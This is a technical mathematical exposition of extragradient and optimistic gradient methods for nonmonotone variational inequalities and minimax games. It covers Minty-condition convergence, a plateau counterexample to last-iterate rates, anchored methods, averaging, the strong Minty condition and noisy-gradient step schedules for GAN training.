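‖F(z⁺)‖² ≤ ‖F(z)‖² − (1 − γ²L²)‖F(z) − F(z̄)‖².

When F is monotone, the residual therefore never increases, so the last iterate has the smallest residual and satisfies the bound 2L‖z_0 − z*‖/√(K + 1).

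The Minty condition does not relate z to z⁺, so without monotonicity the residual can rise. In the minimization of x²/(1 + x²) from x = 3, for example, the residual starts at 0.06. With L = 2 and the step 1/(√2·L), the iterates move towards 0 and cross the steep part of the curve near x = 0.58, where the residual exceeds 0.6, before it falls to zero. The initial residual is small because the curve is flat at x = 3, even though the iterate is far from the minimizer. Because the residual can rise in this way, the theorem bounds the smallest residual over the run. The whole sequence of residuals does converge to zero, since their squares have a finite sum, but the Minty condition does not give a rate for the last one.

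### A vanishing residual and convergence to a point

The distances ‖z_k − z*‖ never increase, so the iterates are bounded and have at least one limit point. F is continuous and the residual tends to zero, so every limit point is stationary. These facts do not rule out several limit points.

If a limit point p is itself a Minty solution, the decrease inequality holds with p in place of z*, so the distance from the iterates to p never increases. Since this distance goes to zero along a subsequence, it goes to zero along the whole sequence. The iterates therefore converge to a single point if every stationary point is a Minty solution. Dang and Lan assume this condition, and it holds for every monotone or pseudomonotone F.

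The iterates also converge to a single point if the stationary points are isolated. The step length γ‖F(z̄_k)‖ goes to zero, and a bounded sequence whose steps shrink to zero cannot keep moving between separated regions, so its limit points form a connected set. These limit points are all at the same distance from z*, because ‖z_k − z*‖ converges. The iterates can therefore fail to converge only if the stationary set has a connected subset with more than one point that lies on a sphere around z*.

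*Optimistic Dual Extrapolation for Coherent Non-monotone Variational Inequalities* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses the game x²y² to separate the solution concepts, and the same game shows the difference between these limits. Its operator is F(z) = (2xy², −2x²y), so ⟨F(z), z⟩ = 0 everywhere and the origin is a Minty solution. It is the only Minty solution, although every point on either axis is stationary and every point on the y-axis is a saddle point. The stationary points are not isolated, but a circle around the origin meets the axes in only four points, so extragradient with small enough steps still converges to a single point.

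That point is usually not the origin. The exact flow conserves x² + y² and moves along the circle towards the y-axis. From (1, 1), extragradient with very small steps follows the circle closely and ends near (0, 1.41), a saddle point about as far from the Minty solution as the start. From (1, 0), the method never moves because that point is stationary, but it is not a saddle point, since the maximizing player would gain from any change in y.

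According to a theorem of Mertikopoulos and colleagues, the extragradient version of mirror descent reaches a saddle point in every coherent problem, but this needs a qualification here. The proof finds a limit point, shows that it satisfies the Stampacchia inequality, and then relies on the distance to it decreasing. That distance decreases for Minty solutions, but coherence does not guarantee that a Stampacchia solution is a Minty solution.

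The operator F(x) = x(x − 1)² on [−1, 2] is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. The point 0 is the only minimizer and the only Minty solution, so the problem is coherent. Since L = 8, the trial point for any x > 1 satisfies x̄ − 1 ≥ (1 − 8γ)(x − 1), which is positive for γ < 1/8. F increases to the right of 1, so the real step is no longer than the trial step. Every run that starts above 1 therefore stays above 1, decreases, and converges to the inflection point at 1 instead of the minimizer.

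The theorem becomes correct if every Stampacchia solution is also a Minty solution. Strict coherence guarantees this. If p is a Stampacchia solution, then ⟨F(p), p − z*⟩ ≤ 0, which under strict coherence is possible only if p is a saddle point. The polynomial game is strictly coherent, so extragradient converges to the origin from every starting point in the square.

### One gradient per step

In the optimistic method the trial step reuses an old gradient. Write g_k = F(z̄_k) for the gradient at the trial point, so that

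z̄_k = z_k − γg_{k−1} and z_{k+1} = z_k − γg_k.

The run starts with g_{−1} = F(z_0). The first half of the extragradient proof goes through with g_{k−1} in place of F(z), and gives

‖z_{k+1} − z*‖² ≤ ‖z_k − z*‖² + γ²‖g_k − g_{k−1}‖² − γ²‖g_{k−1}‖².

The second half breaks. The two gradients in the middle term come from consecutive trial points, which lie further apart than a point and its own trial point. Their difference is

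z̄_k − z̄_{k−1} = −γg_{k−1} − γ(g_{k−1} − g_{k−2}),

so it contains the previous change in gradient as well as the previous gradient. Let d_k = ‖g_k − g_{k−1}‖², with d_{−1} = 0. Lipschitz continuity yields

d_k ≤ 2γ²L²(‖g_{k−1}‖² + d_{k−1}).

The change at one step thus depends on the change one step earlier, and the distance to z* alone need not decrease. The remedy is to add the leftover term to the quantity that the proof tracks. Let Φ_k = ‖z_k − z*‖² + γ²d_{k−1}. Combining the two inequalities gives

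Φ_{k+1} ≤ Φ_k − γ²(1 − 4γ²L²)(‖g_{k−1}‖² + d_{k−1}),

which is a decrease for every γ < 1/(2L). At γ = 1/(2√2·L) the factor is 1/(16L²), and summing bounds the best residual among z_0 and the trial points by 4L‖z_0 − z*‖/√(K + 1).

The optimistic method's bound is twice the extragradient bound at the same number of iterations, but it uses about half as many gradients. With N gradient evaluations each, the bounds are roughly 4L/√N times the initial distance for the optimistic method and 2.8L/√N times for extragradient. These are worst-case bounds, and on xy the optimistic method needed fewer gradients than extragradient. The rest of the analysis still applies. The distance between z_k and z̄_k is γ‖g_{k−1}‖, which goes to zero, so every limit point of the iterates is stationary.

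Song and colleagues showed that a related method, which uses one gradient per iteration, has explicit global guarantees beyond the monotone case. It uses dual averaging, which builds each new point from the starting point and a weighted sum of all past gradients. If a Minty solution exists, the method reaches accuracy ε in on the order of 1/ε² iterations, the same order as extragradient. This guarantee also covers only the best iterate.

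Chakraborty and Nedić (2025), in *Popov Mirror-Prox Method for Variational Inequalities*, prove the corresponding result for the optimistic method itself, which they call Popov's method, with constraints and general distances. They assume that a Minty solution exists, but they don't need monotonicity or a bounded feasible set. They measure the residual at z_k rather than at the trial point. In the Euclidean case, one choice of their free parameters gives the step size 1/(3L) and the bound 6L‖z_0 − z*‖/√(K + 1).

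### Constraints and other distances

With a feasible set Z, both extragradient steps end in a projection, and z − z̄ no longer equals γF(z). Arefizadeh and Nedić (2024), in *Non-Monotone Variational Inequalities*, write out the proof for this case. The projection that produces z⁺ supplies one inequality, which they apply with z* as the comparison point. The projection that produces z̄ supplies another, with z⁺ as the comparison point. The Minty inequality at z̄ and Lipschitz continuity then play the same parts as before, and the result is

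‖z⁺ − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − (1 − γ²L²)‖z − z̄‖².

The length of the trial step, ‖z − z̄‖, replaces γ‖F(z)‖. It is zero exactly when z is a Stampacchia solution, so ‖z − z̄‖/γ serves as a projected residual, and it satisfies the same bound 2L‖z_0 − z*‖/√(K + 1). The paper's abstract states convergence to a solution, but the theorem with a single Minty solution proves only that every limit point is a solution.

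Dang and Lan turn this into a bound on the gap at the trial point z̄. The projection inequality for z̄ is ⟨F(z), z̄ − w⟩ ≤ ⟨z − z̄, z̄ − w⟩/γ for every feasible w. Replacing F(z) by F(z̄) adds at most L‖z − z̄‖·‖z̄ − w‖ to the right side. If Z has diameter D, the gap at z̄ is therefore at most (L + 1/γ)·D·‖z − z̄‖. At γ = 1/(√2·L), the best trial point has a gap of at most about 3.4·L·D·‖z_0 − z*‖/√(K + 1).

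In the polynomial game, F has Lipschitz constant L ≈ 90 on the square, attained at the corner (1, 1). Starting from that corner, the general bound guarantees a projected residual of 0.01 only after about 650 million iterations.

However, the game satisfies a stronger condition than Minty's, ⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ σ‖z − z*‖² with σ > 0, which gives faster convergence. The proof then has an additional term, −2γσ‖z̄ − z*‖². With γ = 1/(√2·L) and σ ≤ L/(2√2), each step multiplies the squared distance to z* by at most 1 − γσ. This factor is 0.987 for the polynomial game, so reaching the same accuracy takes fewer than 1,500 iterations.

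Plain gradient descent-ascent also converges under this inequality, because the projected step multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − 2γσ + γ²L². However, this requires γ < 2σ/L² ≈ 0.0004, while extragradient allows steps up to 0.011. With the best such step, the bound for the plain method is about 56,000 iterations. The look-ahead therefore helps here too, although convergence does not require it.

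Song and colleagues prove a linear rate for their one-gradient method under the same strengthened inequality. Arefizadeh and Nedić instead assume that F stays close to some strongly monotone operator φ with constant μ, in the sense that ‖φ(z) − F(z)‖ ≤ d‖z − z*‖ with d < μ, where z* solves the problem for φ. This implies the strengthened inequality with σ = μ − d, and extragradient then converges to z*. If F is Lipschitz and F(z*) = 0, the strengthened inequality also implies their assumption, because φ(z) = μ(z − z*) satisfies it once μ is large enough. For the polynomial game, μ = 2,500 is large enough.

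Other distances change the constants more than the argument. Mertikopoulos and colleagues replace ½‖z − z*‖² by a Bregman divergence D(z*, z) built from a function with strong convexity constant κ, and obtain

D(z*, z⁺) ≤ D(z*, z) − ½(κ − γ²L²/κ)‖z − z̄‖²,

which is a decrease for γ < κ/L. They call this method optimistic mirror descent, although it computes two gradients per iteration and is the extragradient method in the terms used here.

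Dang and Lan's rate of order 1/√k for the gap comes from the same kind of recursion. Their bound on the gap also requires the gradient of the distance-generating function to be Lipschitz, and the bound is multiplied by the Lipschitz constant. Entropy violates this condition at the boundary of the simplex, where a probability is zero, so Dang and Lan shift every probability by δ/n, where n is the dimension and δ = 10⁻¹⁶. The constant becomes 1 + n/δ, which is more than 10¹⁶, so the bound for entropy is too large to be useful at any realistic number of iterations. Their bound on the projected residual does not contain this constant.

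Song and colleagues avoid the second condition by using the square of a norm, which only has to be strongly convex. This covers the p-norms for 1 < p ≤ 2. For p > 2, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a bound of order 1/εᵖ iterations under the Minty condition.

### Without a global Lipschitz constant

The proofs use L only on the region the iterates visit, but choosing γ in advance requires a bound on F there, and the region depends on the unknown z*. If F is only Hölder continuous, meaning that ‖F(z) − F(w)‖ ≤ L‖z − w‖^ν for some ν between 0 and 1, Dang and Lan use a step that shrinks with the planned number of iterations k and get a best residual of order k^(−ν/2). If F is only continuous, they add a line search, which shortens the step until a test succeeds, and prove convergence without a rate.

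Chakraborty and Nedić match the order k^(−ν/2) with one gradient per iteration. For ν < 1, their step size is c/(K + 1)^a, where K + 1 is the number of iterations, c is any positive constant and a < ½, so the method doesn't require knowing L. The best exponent is a = (1 − ν)/2, so reaching the optimal rate still requires knowing ν. In the Lipschitz case, ν = 1, the step size depends on L.

Neither result covers an operator that grows faster than linearly, such as the gradient of a quartic. Choudhury and Loizou (2025), in *Extragradient Method for (L_0, L_1)-Lipschitz Root-finding Problems*, allow the Lipschitz constant to grow with the operator. For a twice differentiable minimax problem their condition says that the Jacobian J of F, its matrix of partial derivatives, satisfies

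‖J(z)‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖F(z)‖^α for some α between 0 and 1.

Their step sizes shrink where the gradient is large. For α = 1 and problems with a weak Minty solution, the trial step size is 0.56/(L₀ + L₁‖F(z_k)‖), and the real step size is half that. The proven rates are global for monotone problems. For the weak Minty class, which contains every problem with a Minty solution, the guarantee covers only starts near the solution.

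Even this condition does not hold globally for the polynomial of Mertikopoulos and colleagues. Along the y-axis, F(0, y) = (0, 2y) grows linearly, while the second derivative in x, 2y⁴ − 2y² + 2, grows like y⁴. No choice of L₀, L₁ and α ≤ 1 therefore bounds this derivative in terms of F.

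## A game with a long plateau: convergence without a last-iterate rate

Under the Minty condition, the smallest residual that extragradient has reached after K steps is at most of order 1/√K. No such bound holds for the residual of the last iterate, and a game with a long, nearly flat stretch shows why. Its objective is

f(x, y) = h(x) − h(y),

with one real number for each player and no constraints. The function h is even, and its derivative for x ≥ 0 has three pieces:

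- h′(x) = Lx for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1
- h′(x) = L(2 − x) for 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 − δ/L
- h′(x) = δ for x ≥ 2 − δ/L

The parameter δ can be any number between 0 and L. The graph of h is a valley whose sides begin to flatten at x = ±1 and level off to a slope of magnitude δ, which is almost flat when δ is small. For δ < L, the graph curves downwards between 1 and 2, so the game is neither convex in x nor concave in y.

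The operator is F(z) = (h′(x), h′(y)). Its pieces have slopes L, −L and 0, so F is L-Lipschitz. Since h′(x) always has the same sign as x,

⟨F(z), z⟩ = x·h′(x) + y·h′(y) > 0 for every z ≠ 0.

The origin is therefore a Minty solution and the only stationary point, and extragradient with γ < 1/L converges to it from every start.

### A run with 2,000 quiet steps

Take γ = 1/(2L) and δ = L/1000, and start at x = 3, y = 0. The second player never moves because h′(0) = 0. On the plain, the gradient at the trial point equals the gradient at the current point, so each step lowers x by γδ = 0.0005. The first player needs 2,002 steps to reach the edge at x = 1.999, and the residual stays at L/1000 until then.

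Beyond the edge, the residual is Lu, where u = 2 − x. The trial step takes u to 1.5u, and the real step takes u to u + ½·1.5u = 1.75u. The residual therefore grows by 75% per step until x nears 1. Once x is below 1, each step multiplies x by 0.75.

| Step | x | Residual, in units of L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.001 |
| 2,002 | 1.999 | 0.001 |
| 2,010 | 1.912 | 0.088 |
| 2,014 | 1.175 | 0.825 |
| 2,016 | 0.595 | 0.595 |
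| 2,039 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |

At step 2,014 the residual is 825 times its starting value, although the player is closer to the solution than at any earlier step. With this step size, the general bound on the best iterate's residual is L√(48/(K + 1)), which is 0.154L at that step. The best iterate's residual is 0.001L, well within the bound, but the last iterate's is five times the bound.

### No bound from L and the starting distance alone

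A smaller δ delays the peak without changing L or the starting distance. Suppose the last residual after K steps were at most φ(K) for every L-Lipschitz operator with a Minty solution at distance 3 from the start, where φ(K) goes to zero. Then φ(K) < L for some K. With this K fixed, x_K depends continuously on δ because it is computed from finitely many evaluations of h′. At δ = L, the bound keeps the residual below L, so |x_K| < 1. As δ goes to 0, the steps on the plain shrink to zero and x_K goes to 3. So for some δ in between, x_K = 1, where the residual is L, which contradicts the bound.

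For each fixed δ, the last iterate still converges geometrically once it has left the plateau. But how long it takes to leave depends on δ, so no rate that depends only on L and the starting distance holds for the whole family of games.

The argument extends beyond extragradient to any method, including the optimistic method, that has step coefficients fixed in advance and stays put when it starts at a stationary point. It does not apply to a method that returns the best point so far, because that choice can jump as δ varies, or to a randomly chosen iterate. Gorbunov, Loizou and Gidel (2022), in *Extragradient Method*, bound the expected squared residual at the trial point of a uniformly random step by a constant over K, assuming only a Minty solution, a Lipschitz operator and a real step at most half as long as the trial step. A random iterate is rarely near the peak. In the run above, only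 three of the first 2,017 iterates have a residual above L/2.

### When the plateau is exactly flat

At δ = 0 the inner product ⟨F(z), z⟩ is still nonnegative, so the origin remains a Minty solution. But every point with |x| ≥ 2 and y = 0 is now stationary, and extragradient started at (3, 0) never moves. That point is not a Minty solution, because at z = (1, 0) the operator is (L, 0) and z − (3, 0) is (−2, 0), so their inner product is −2L. It is not a saddle point either, because the minimizing player could move to x = 0 and lower f by L.

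Anagnostides and colleagues build a similar landscape on the interval [0, 1] with a function that is zero except in one narrow dip. The bottom of the dip is the Minty solution, and every point outside the dip is a Stampacchia solution. They use this function to show that finding the Minty solution itself can take a lot of computation, since gradients on the flat part don't indicate where the dip is.

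Without the Minty condition, a plateau may never end. Lee and Kim (2021), in *Fast Extra Gradient Methods for Smooth Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, construct a game in which f depends only on x − y, and F is the same nonzero multiple of (1, 1) everywhere on the line x = y. Any method that starts at the origin and moves along combinations of the gradients it has computed stays on this line, so its residual never changes. The Minty condition excludes this game because an iterate that keeps moving in one direction along a line eventually moves away from any given point.

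### Monotone operators: comparing consecutive iterates

In the plateau game the residual rises because F grows while the player moves along −F. On the slope between 1 and 2, two consecutive iterates z and z⁺ satisfy

⟨F(z⁺) − F(z), z⁺ − z⟩ = −L‖z⁺ − z‖².

Monotonicity forbids a negative value here, but the Minty inequality does not.

For monotone F, as shown earlier, the extragradient residual never rises, so the best-iterate bound also holds for the last iterate, with a squared residual of order 1/K. Gorbunov and colleagues were the first to prove this rate from monotonicity and Lipschitz continuity alone. An earlier result by Golowich and co-authors also required the Jacobian of F to be Lipschitz, and its constant could be far larger than L. Gorbunov and colleagues found their proof with a computer. They wrote the largest possible one-step growth of the squared residual as a semidefinite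 program, a convex optimization problem that standard software can solve. The maximum growth was zero up to numerical error. The solver's dual variables showed which inequalities to combine: monotonicity between z and z⁺, monotonicity between the trial point and z⁺, and the Lipschitz bound between the trial point and z⁺.

The result depends on the trial step and the real step having the same size. When the real step is at most half as long as the trial step, their numerical search found problems where the residual rises, even among operators that satisfy a stronger condition than monotonicity. The search also found that the residual at the trial points can rise, which is why the bound concerns the iterates z_k.

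Upadhyaya, Latafat and Giselsson (2025), in *A Lyapunov analysis of Korpelevich's extragradient method with fast and flexible extensions*, sharpen the result. They show that K times the squared residual goes to zero for every γ < 1/L, and they extend the analysis to constraints. The quantity that falls at every step is then

2⟨z − z⁺, F(z) − F(z̄)⟩/γ + (‖z⁺ − z̄‖² + ‖z − z⁺‖²)/γ²,

where z̄ is the trial point. Without constraints it reduces to ‖F(z)‖². It contains no solution, so an algorithm can compute it while running. Upadhyaya and colleagues use it in a line search that mixes extragradient steps with faster directions, such as approximate Newton steps.

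### Anchoring and negative comonotonicity

Extragradient's last-iterate rate of 1/√K for the residual is the best possible for that method, up to constants. Other methods converge faster by pulling each iterate back towards the starting point, which is called anchoring. Lee and Kim credit Yoon and Ryu (2021) with the first explicit anchored method for monotone Lipschitz operators. Its residual falls like 1/K, and Yoon and Ryu also proved that no first-order method can improve on that order.

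Lee and Kim extend the rate to some nonmonotone operators. They assume negative comonotonicity with ρ < 1/(2L):

⟨F(z) − F(w), z − w⟩ ≥ −ρ‖F(z) − F(w)‖² for every pair z, w.

Their method first forms the anchored point a_k = z_k + (z_0 − z_k)/(k + 1), then takes two steps from it:

- z̄_k = a_k − (k/(k + 1))(1/L − 2ρ)F(z_k)
- z_{k+1} = a_k − F(z̄_k)/L + (k/(k + 1))·2ρF(z_k)

The proof shows where each kind of inequality enters. It tracks the quantity

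V_k = (½k²(1/L − 2ρ) + kρ)‖F(z_k)‖² − k⟨F(z_k), z_0 − z_k⟩,

which starts at zero. The two-point inequality between z_k and z_{k+1}, together with the Lipschitz bound, shows that V_k never increases, so V_k ≤ 0. Only then does the solution z* come in, through ⟨F(z_k), z* − z_k⟩ ≤ ρ‖F(z_k)‖². Combining the two and dividing by ‖F(z_k)‖ gives

‖F(z_k)‖ ≤ 2‖z_0 − z*‖ / ((1/L − 2ρ)k).

A one-point condition is enough for the final step, but not to show that V_k decreases. It cannot replace the two-point condition here, because the anchored method has fixed coefficients and stays at a stationary point if it starts there, so the continuity argument on the plateau game applies to it too.

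A method with a better worst-case rate can still be slower on a particular game. On f = xy, Lee and Kim calculate that their method, started at (1, 0), is at distance 1/(2l + 1) from the solution after 4l + 2 steps, which matches their bound exactly. After 102 steps the distance is about 0.02. Extragradient with γ = 0.5 reaches a distance of 3 × 10⁻⁵ in 100 steps, because it has no term pulling the iterates back toward the starting point.

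*Accelerated Algorithms for Constrained Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization and Comonotone Inclusion* (Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng, 2022) extends the 1/K rate to constrained problems. It measures progress by the smallest norm of F(z) + c, where c ranges over the vectors that point out of the feasible set at z (its normal cone). One of the paper's two algorithms allows ρ up to 1/(20L), and the iterates converge to a single solution. The other allows every ρ < 1/(2L), but the paper proves convergence to a single point only for the monotone case.

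Negative comonotonicity and the Minty condition do not imply each other. In the plateau game the operator drops from L at x = 1 to δ at x = 3, which requires ρ ≥ 2/(L − δ), more than four times the limit of 1/(2L). Since the plain is infinitely long, no ρ works for the whole game. Conversely, Lee and Kim test their method on

f(x, y) = −x²/6 + (2√2/3)xy + y²/6,

which has L = 1 and ρ = 1/3. Here ⟨F(z), z⟩ = −‖z‖²/3, so the Minty condition fails. Their method converges to the origin while anchored methods designed for convex-concave problems diverge. But the origin is not a saddle point, since for y = 0 the minimizing player sits at the maximum of −x²/6. The accelerated rate is a rate for stationary points, whereas a Minty solution is always a saddle point.

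### Why the average iterate is no substitute

For monotone problems, the gap max over w of ⟨F(w), z − w⟩, where the comparison point w stays near the solution, falls like 1/K for extragradient's average iterate and only like 1/√K for its last iterate. This raises the question of whether the average could replace the last iterate under the Minty condition, if the last iterate has no rate there.

In convex-concave games, the argument for averaging uses Jensen's inequality, by which f at the mean of the x_k is at most the mean of the values f(x_k, y). This inequality fails in the plateau game. For small δ, h is 0 at x = 0 and about L at x = 3, so the mean of the two values is about 0.5L, but h is 0.875L at the midpoint x = 1.5. The residual is close to zero at both endpoints and L/2 at the midpoint.

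In the run from x = 3, the mean of the iterates lags far behind the last iterate because it includes 2,000 points from the plain. The mean reaches x = 1, where its residual is L, only after about 5,030 steps, when the last iterate is already less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ from the origin. After that, the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/K, so its residual takes about five million steps to return to L/1000.

Anagnostides and colleagues show that the failure goes deeper than slow averages. They work with expected solutions, which are probability distributions over feasible points that satisfy the Stampacchia inequality on average:

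E⟨F(z), z′ − z⟩ ≥ 0 for every feasible z′.

If F is monotone and continuous, the mean of such a distribution is an ordinary solution, by the same argument used for the average iterate. Anagnostides and colleagues call this equilibrium collapse, and fast algorithms for monotone problems rely on it.

Under the Minty condition, the mean of an expected solution may not be a solution. Their example is F(x, y) = (2 + y)(−y, x) on the square [−1, 1]². The inner product ⟨F(z), z⟩ is zero everywhere, so the origin is a Minty solution. Suppose z is (0, −1) with probability ¾ and (0, 1) with probability ¼. F equals (1, 0) at the first point and (−3, 0) at the second, so F(z) and ⟨F(z), z⟩ both have mean zero, and the distribution is an exact expected solution. Its mean is (0, −½), where F = (0.75, 0). A step left from there stays in the square and has a negative inner product with F, so the mean is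 not a solution, and neither is either of the two original points.

Such distributions arise from ordinary dynamics. Under this field's exact flow, dz/dt = −F(z), the point moves around a circle at angular speed 2 + y, so it spends more time where y is negative. On the unit circle, its time average converges to (0, √3 − 2) ≈ (0, −0.27), where the residual is about 0.46.

This F is not the operator of any minimax problem, since ∂F₁/∂y = −2 − 2y while −∂F₂/∂x = −2 − y, and for a minimax problem the two must agree. But a minimax version exists. For

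f(x, y) = 2xy + x²y²/2

on the same square, F(z) = (2 + xy)(y, −x), and ⟨F(z), z⟩ is again zero everywhere. Put probability 3/11 on (1, 1) and 8/11 on (−½, −½). At these points F equals (3, −3) and (−9/8, 9/8), so its mean is zero and the distribution is an exact expected solution. Its mean is (−1/11, −1/11), but the only Stampacchia solution is the origin.

When extragradient converges to a point, the average of its iterates converges to the same point. Without monotonicity, the average loses only its guarantee for finite runs.

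### The strong Minty condition

A one-point condition can give a last-iterate rate if it controls the distance to the solution tightly enough. The strengthened inequality that the polynomial game satisfies does so. This is the strong Minty condition, which asks for some m > 0 with

⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ m‖z − z*‖² for all z.

Extragradient then shrinks the distance to z* geometrically. The last iterate's residual is at most L times this distance, so it converges to zero at the same rate. The condition also implies ‖F(z)‖ ≥ m‖z − z*‖, so the residual cannot be small far from the solution.

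In the plateau game on the interval from 0 to 3, the best constant is m = δ/3, or L/3000 for the run above. With γ = 1/(√2·L), this guarantees that the residual stays below L/1000 after about 68,000 steps, though the actual run needs only about 1,450. Such a guarantee is possible because it depends on δ through m, whereas the hypothetical bound φ(K) had to be independent of δ.

*Beyond Maximum Likelihood* (Zhu, Lee and Xie, 2025) applies the condition to a statistical estimation problem rather than a game. A generalized linear model predicts the mean of a response, such as a count, by passing a weighted sum of known variables through a fixed function. The standard way to find the weights β is maximum likelihood, which picks those that make the observed data most probable. But if the function has flat parts, the likelihood has plateaus.

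Their example has one observation, equal to 1, and a predicted mean e^β clipped to lie between c and C. With c = ½ and C = 2, the likelihood is highest at β = 0, but its gradient is zero wherever clipping is active, so gradient ascent started at β = 5 never moves, as in the plateau game with δ = 0. Zhu and colleagues instead use the field V(β) = predicted mean − observation, which leaves out the slope of the clipped function. At β = 5 it equals 1, and the iterates move steadily towards 0.

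With many observations, V is the average of the mismatches, each multiplied by that observation's variables. Under the strong Minty condition, Zhu and colleagues prove that each step of the plain iteration β − ηV(β) with η = m/L² multiplies the squared distance to the solution by at most 1 − m²/L², where L is the Lipschitz constant of V. They assume the inequality for every β, which a clipped mean cannot satisfy because V is bounded while the right side grows with the square of the distance to the solution. But the iterates never get farther from the solution, so the inequality only has to hold on a ball around it. The one-observation example satisfies it for |β| ≤ 5 with m = 0.1.

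The simulations with a smoother function, log(1 + e^s), where s is the weighted sum, used 10 variables and 1,000 observations. After 20 iterations, the mean squared error in the weights was 0.21 for their method and 0.34 for maximum likelihood. After 200 iterations, it was 0.05 for their method and 0.09 for maximum likelihood. When both methods ran to convergence, maximum likelihood had a slightly lower error, as theory predicts for a correctly specified model. On real hourly bike-rental counts, using the clipped function, their method predicted better with a linear model, and maximum likelihood predicted slightly better with a more flexible one.

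## Noisy gradients and the training of GANs

GAN training computes each gradient from a small random batch of images, so the updates use F plus a random error. Small steps normally limit the effect of these errors because they average out over many iterations. This fails on the game f(x, y) = xy, because shrinking the steps weakens extragradient's pull towards the solution as fast as it weakens the noise.

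Suppose that a player who asks for the direction −F(z) receives −F(z) + ξ, where the errors ξ are independent, have mean zero and satisfy E‖ξ‖² = σ². With w = x + iy as before, extragradient with step γ computes

w_{k+1} = (1 − γ² + iγ)w_k + iγ²ξ_k + γξ′_k,

where ξ_k is the error in the trial step and ξ′_k the error in the real step. The expected squared distance to the solution, a_k = E|w_k|², then follows

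a_{k+1} = (1 − γ² + γ⁴)a_k + γ²(1 + γ²)σ².

With a constant step it settles at σ²(1 + γ²)/(1 − γ²). This error floor is 1.67σ² at γ = 0.5, and it tends to σ² rather than to zero as γ shrinks. A decreasing schedule does no better. Subtracting σ² from both sides gives

a_{k+1} − σ² = (1 − γ² + γ⁴)(a_k − σ²) + 2γ⁴σ²,

so a run that starts with a_0 ≥ σ² never gets below σ², whatever the steps. A run that starts closer never improves on its start. Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively*, prove that extragradient with equal trial and real steps fails on this game under every schedule.

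### A long trial step and a short real step

The pull towards the solution comes from the trial step, while most of the noise comes in through the real step. Hsieh and colleagues therefore give the two steps different sizes, γ for the trial step and a smaller η for the real step. On xy the recursion becomes

a_{k+1} = (1 − 2ηγ + η²(1 + γ²))a_k + η²(1 + γ²)σ².

The pull is now of order ηγ and the noise is of order η², so the floor is roughly σ²η(1 + γ²)/(2γ), which goes to zero as η does.

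| Trial step γ | Real step η | Factor on squared distance per step, without noise | Floor (root mean square distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8125 | 1.29σ |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9999 | 1.00σ |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.953 | 0.26σ |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.08σ |

For a nonlinear F the trial step cannot stay long forever. Errors in the trial point then bias the gradient measured there, since the mean of F over a cloud of points is not F at the center of the cloud. Repeating the extragradient proof with independent noise of variance at most σ² and η ≤ γ gives

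E‖z⁺ − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − ηγ(1 − γ²L²)‖F(z)‖² + σ²(η² + 2Lηγ² + L²ηγ³).

The η² term comes from noise in the real step, and the other two come from noise in the trial point. Convergence requires the sum of η_kγ_k to be infinite and the sums of η_k² and η_kγ_k² to be finite. Step sizes γ_k proportional to k^(−1/3) and η_k proportional to k^(−2/3) satisfy these conditions.

Hsieh and colleagues prove that the last iterate then converges almost surely to a solution if F is L-Lipschitz, the noise is unbiased with controlled variance, and the Minty inequality holds at every solution, not just at one. The last assumption also gave convergence to a single point without noise. Under the Minty condition alone, the inequality above still implies that the residual comes arbitrarily close to zero along the run, but the iterates need not converge.

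Their rates require an error bound, meaning that the residual is at least a fixed multiple of the distance to the nearest solution. The inequality then gives an expected squared distance of order k^(−1/3). On xy, with γ_k = k^(−1/3) and η_k = k^(−2/3), the expected squared distance is about 0.6σ²/k^(1/3), or 0.028σ² after 10,000 steps. Because F is linear there, the trial errors cause no bias and γ can stay at 0.5. With this γ and η_k = 2/(k + 10), the expected squared distance falls to about 5σ²/k, or 0.0005σ² after 10,000 steps.

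### Strict coherence, and a correction

Mertikopoulos and colleagues also treat noisy gradients, but only for strictly coherent problems, where the Minty inequality is strict away from the saddle points. For these problems, the extragradient version of mirror descent converges to a saddle point with probability 1 if the feasible set is bounded and the steps shrink by the same rule as for plain mirror descent. F need not be Lipschitz.

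Under strict coherence, the product ⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ itself pulls the iterate toward z*. This pull is of order γ and the noise is of order γ², so shrinking the steps gives convergence even when the look-ahead and update steps are equal. Plain mirror descent has the same guarantee, so the look-ahead adds nothing to it. The theorem cannot extend to all coherent problems, because the xy game is coherent and the method fails on it when gradients are noisy.

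*On the modes of convergence of Stochastic Optimistic Mirror Descent* revises these statements in three places:

- With noise, it proves convergence only with high probability. To end up within a divergence ε of a saddle point with probability 1 − δ, the squared steps must sum to less than a bound proportional to δε².
- Without noise, the divergence to the limit decreases only after some number of iterations, not from the start.
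- In null-coherent problems, the expected divergence is sure not to decrease only for saddle points that satisfy the Minty inequality globally.

The high-probability bound requires very small step sizes. On the square [−1, 1]² with σ = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the squared step sizes may sum to at most 4 × 10⁻⁷, so the sizes of a million steps add up to less than 0.65.

The revisions follow largely from the note's looser definition of coherence, which requires only one saddle point to be a Minty solution. If every saddle point is a Minty solution, as Mertikopoulos and colleagues first required, a standard theorem of Robbins and Siegmund on random sequences with summable expected increases gives convergence with probability 1. But the note's definition is stricter in requiring every Stampacchia solution to be a saddle point, which excludes the operator x(x − 1)² and so repairs the noiseless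 theorem.

### When the trial step cannot shrink

The weak Minty condition allows ⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ to be as low as −ρ‖F(z)‖². This adds an error term of 2ηρ‖F(z̄)‖² to the proof, where z̄ is the trial point. Only the trial step, of size γ, can offset this error, and it contributes ηγ‖F(z̄)‖², so γ must exceed 2ρ. A trial step that shrinks to zero eventually violates this bound, which rules out the remedy of Hsieh and colleagues for every ρ > 0.

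With γ fixed, the bias term 2Lηγ²σ² and the progress term ηγ‖F(z)‖² are both proportional to η, so the method stalls where ‖F(z)‖² is around 2Lγσ², however small η is. One remedy is to average b samples, which divides the variance σ² by b, and Diakonikolas and colleagues prove convergence with growing batches. By the inequality above, reaching a residual of ε takes about 1/ε² iterations with batches of order 1/ε², or 1/ε⁴ samples in all.

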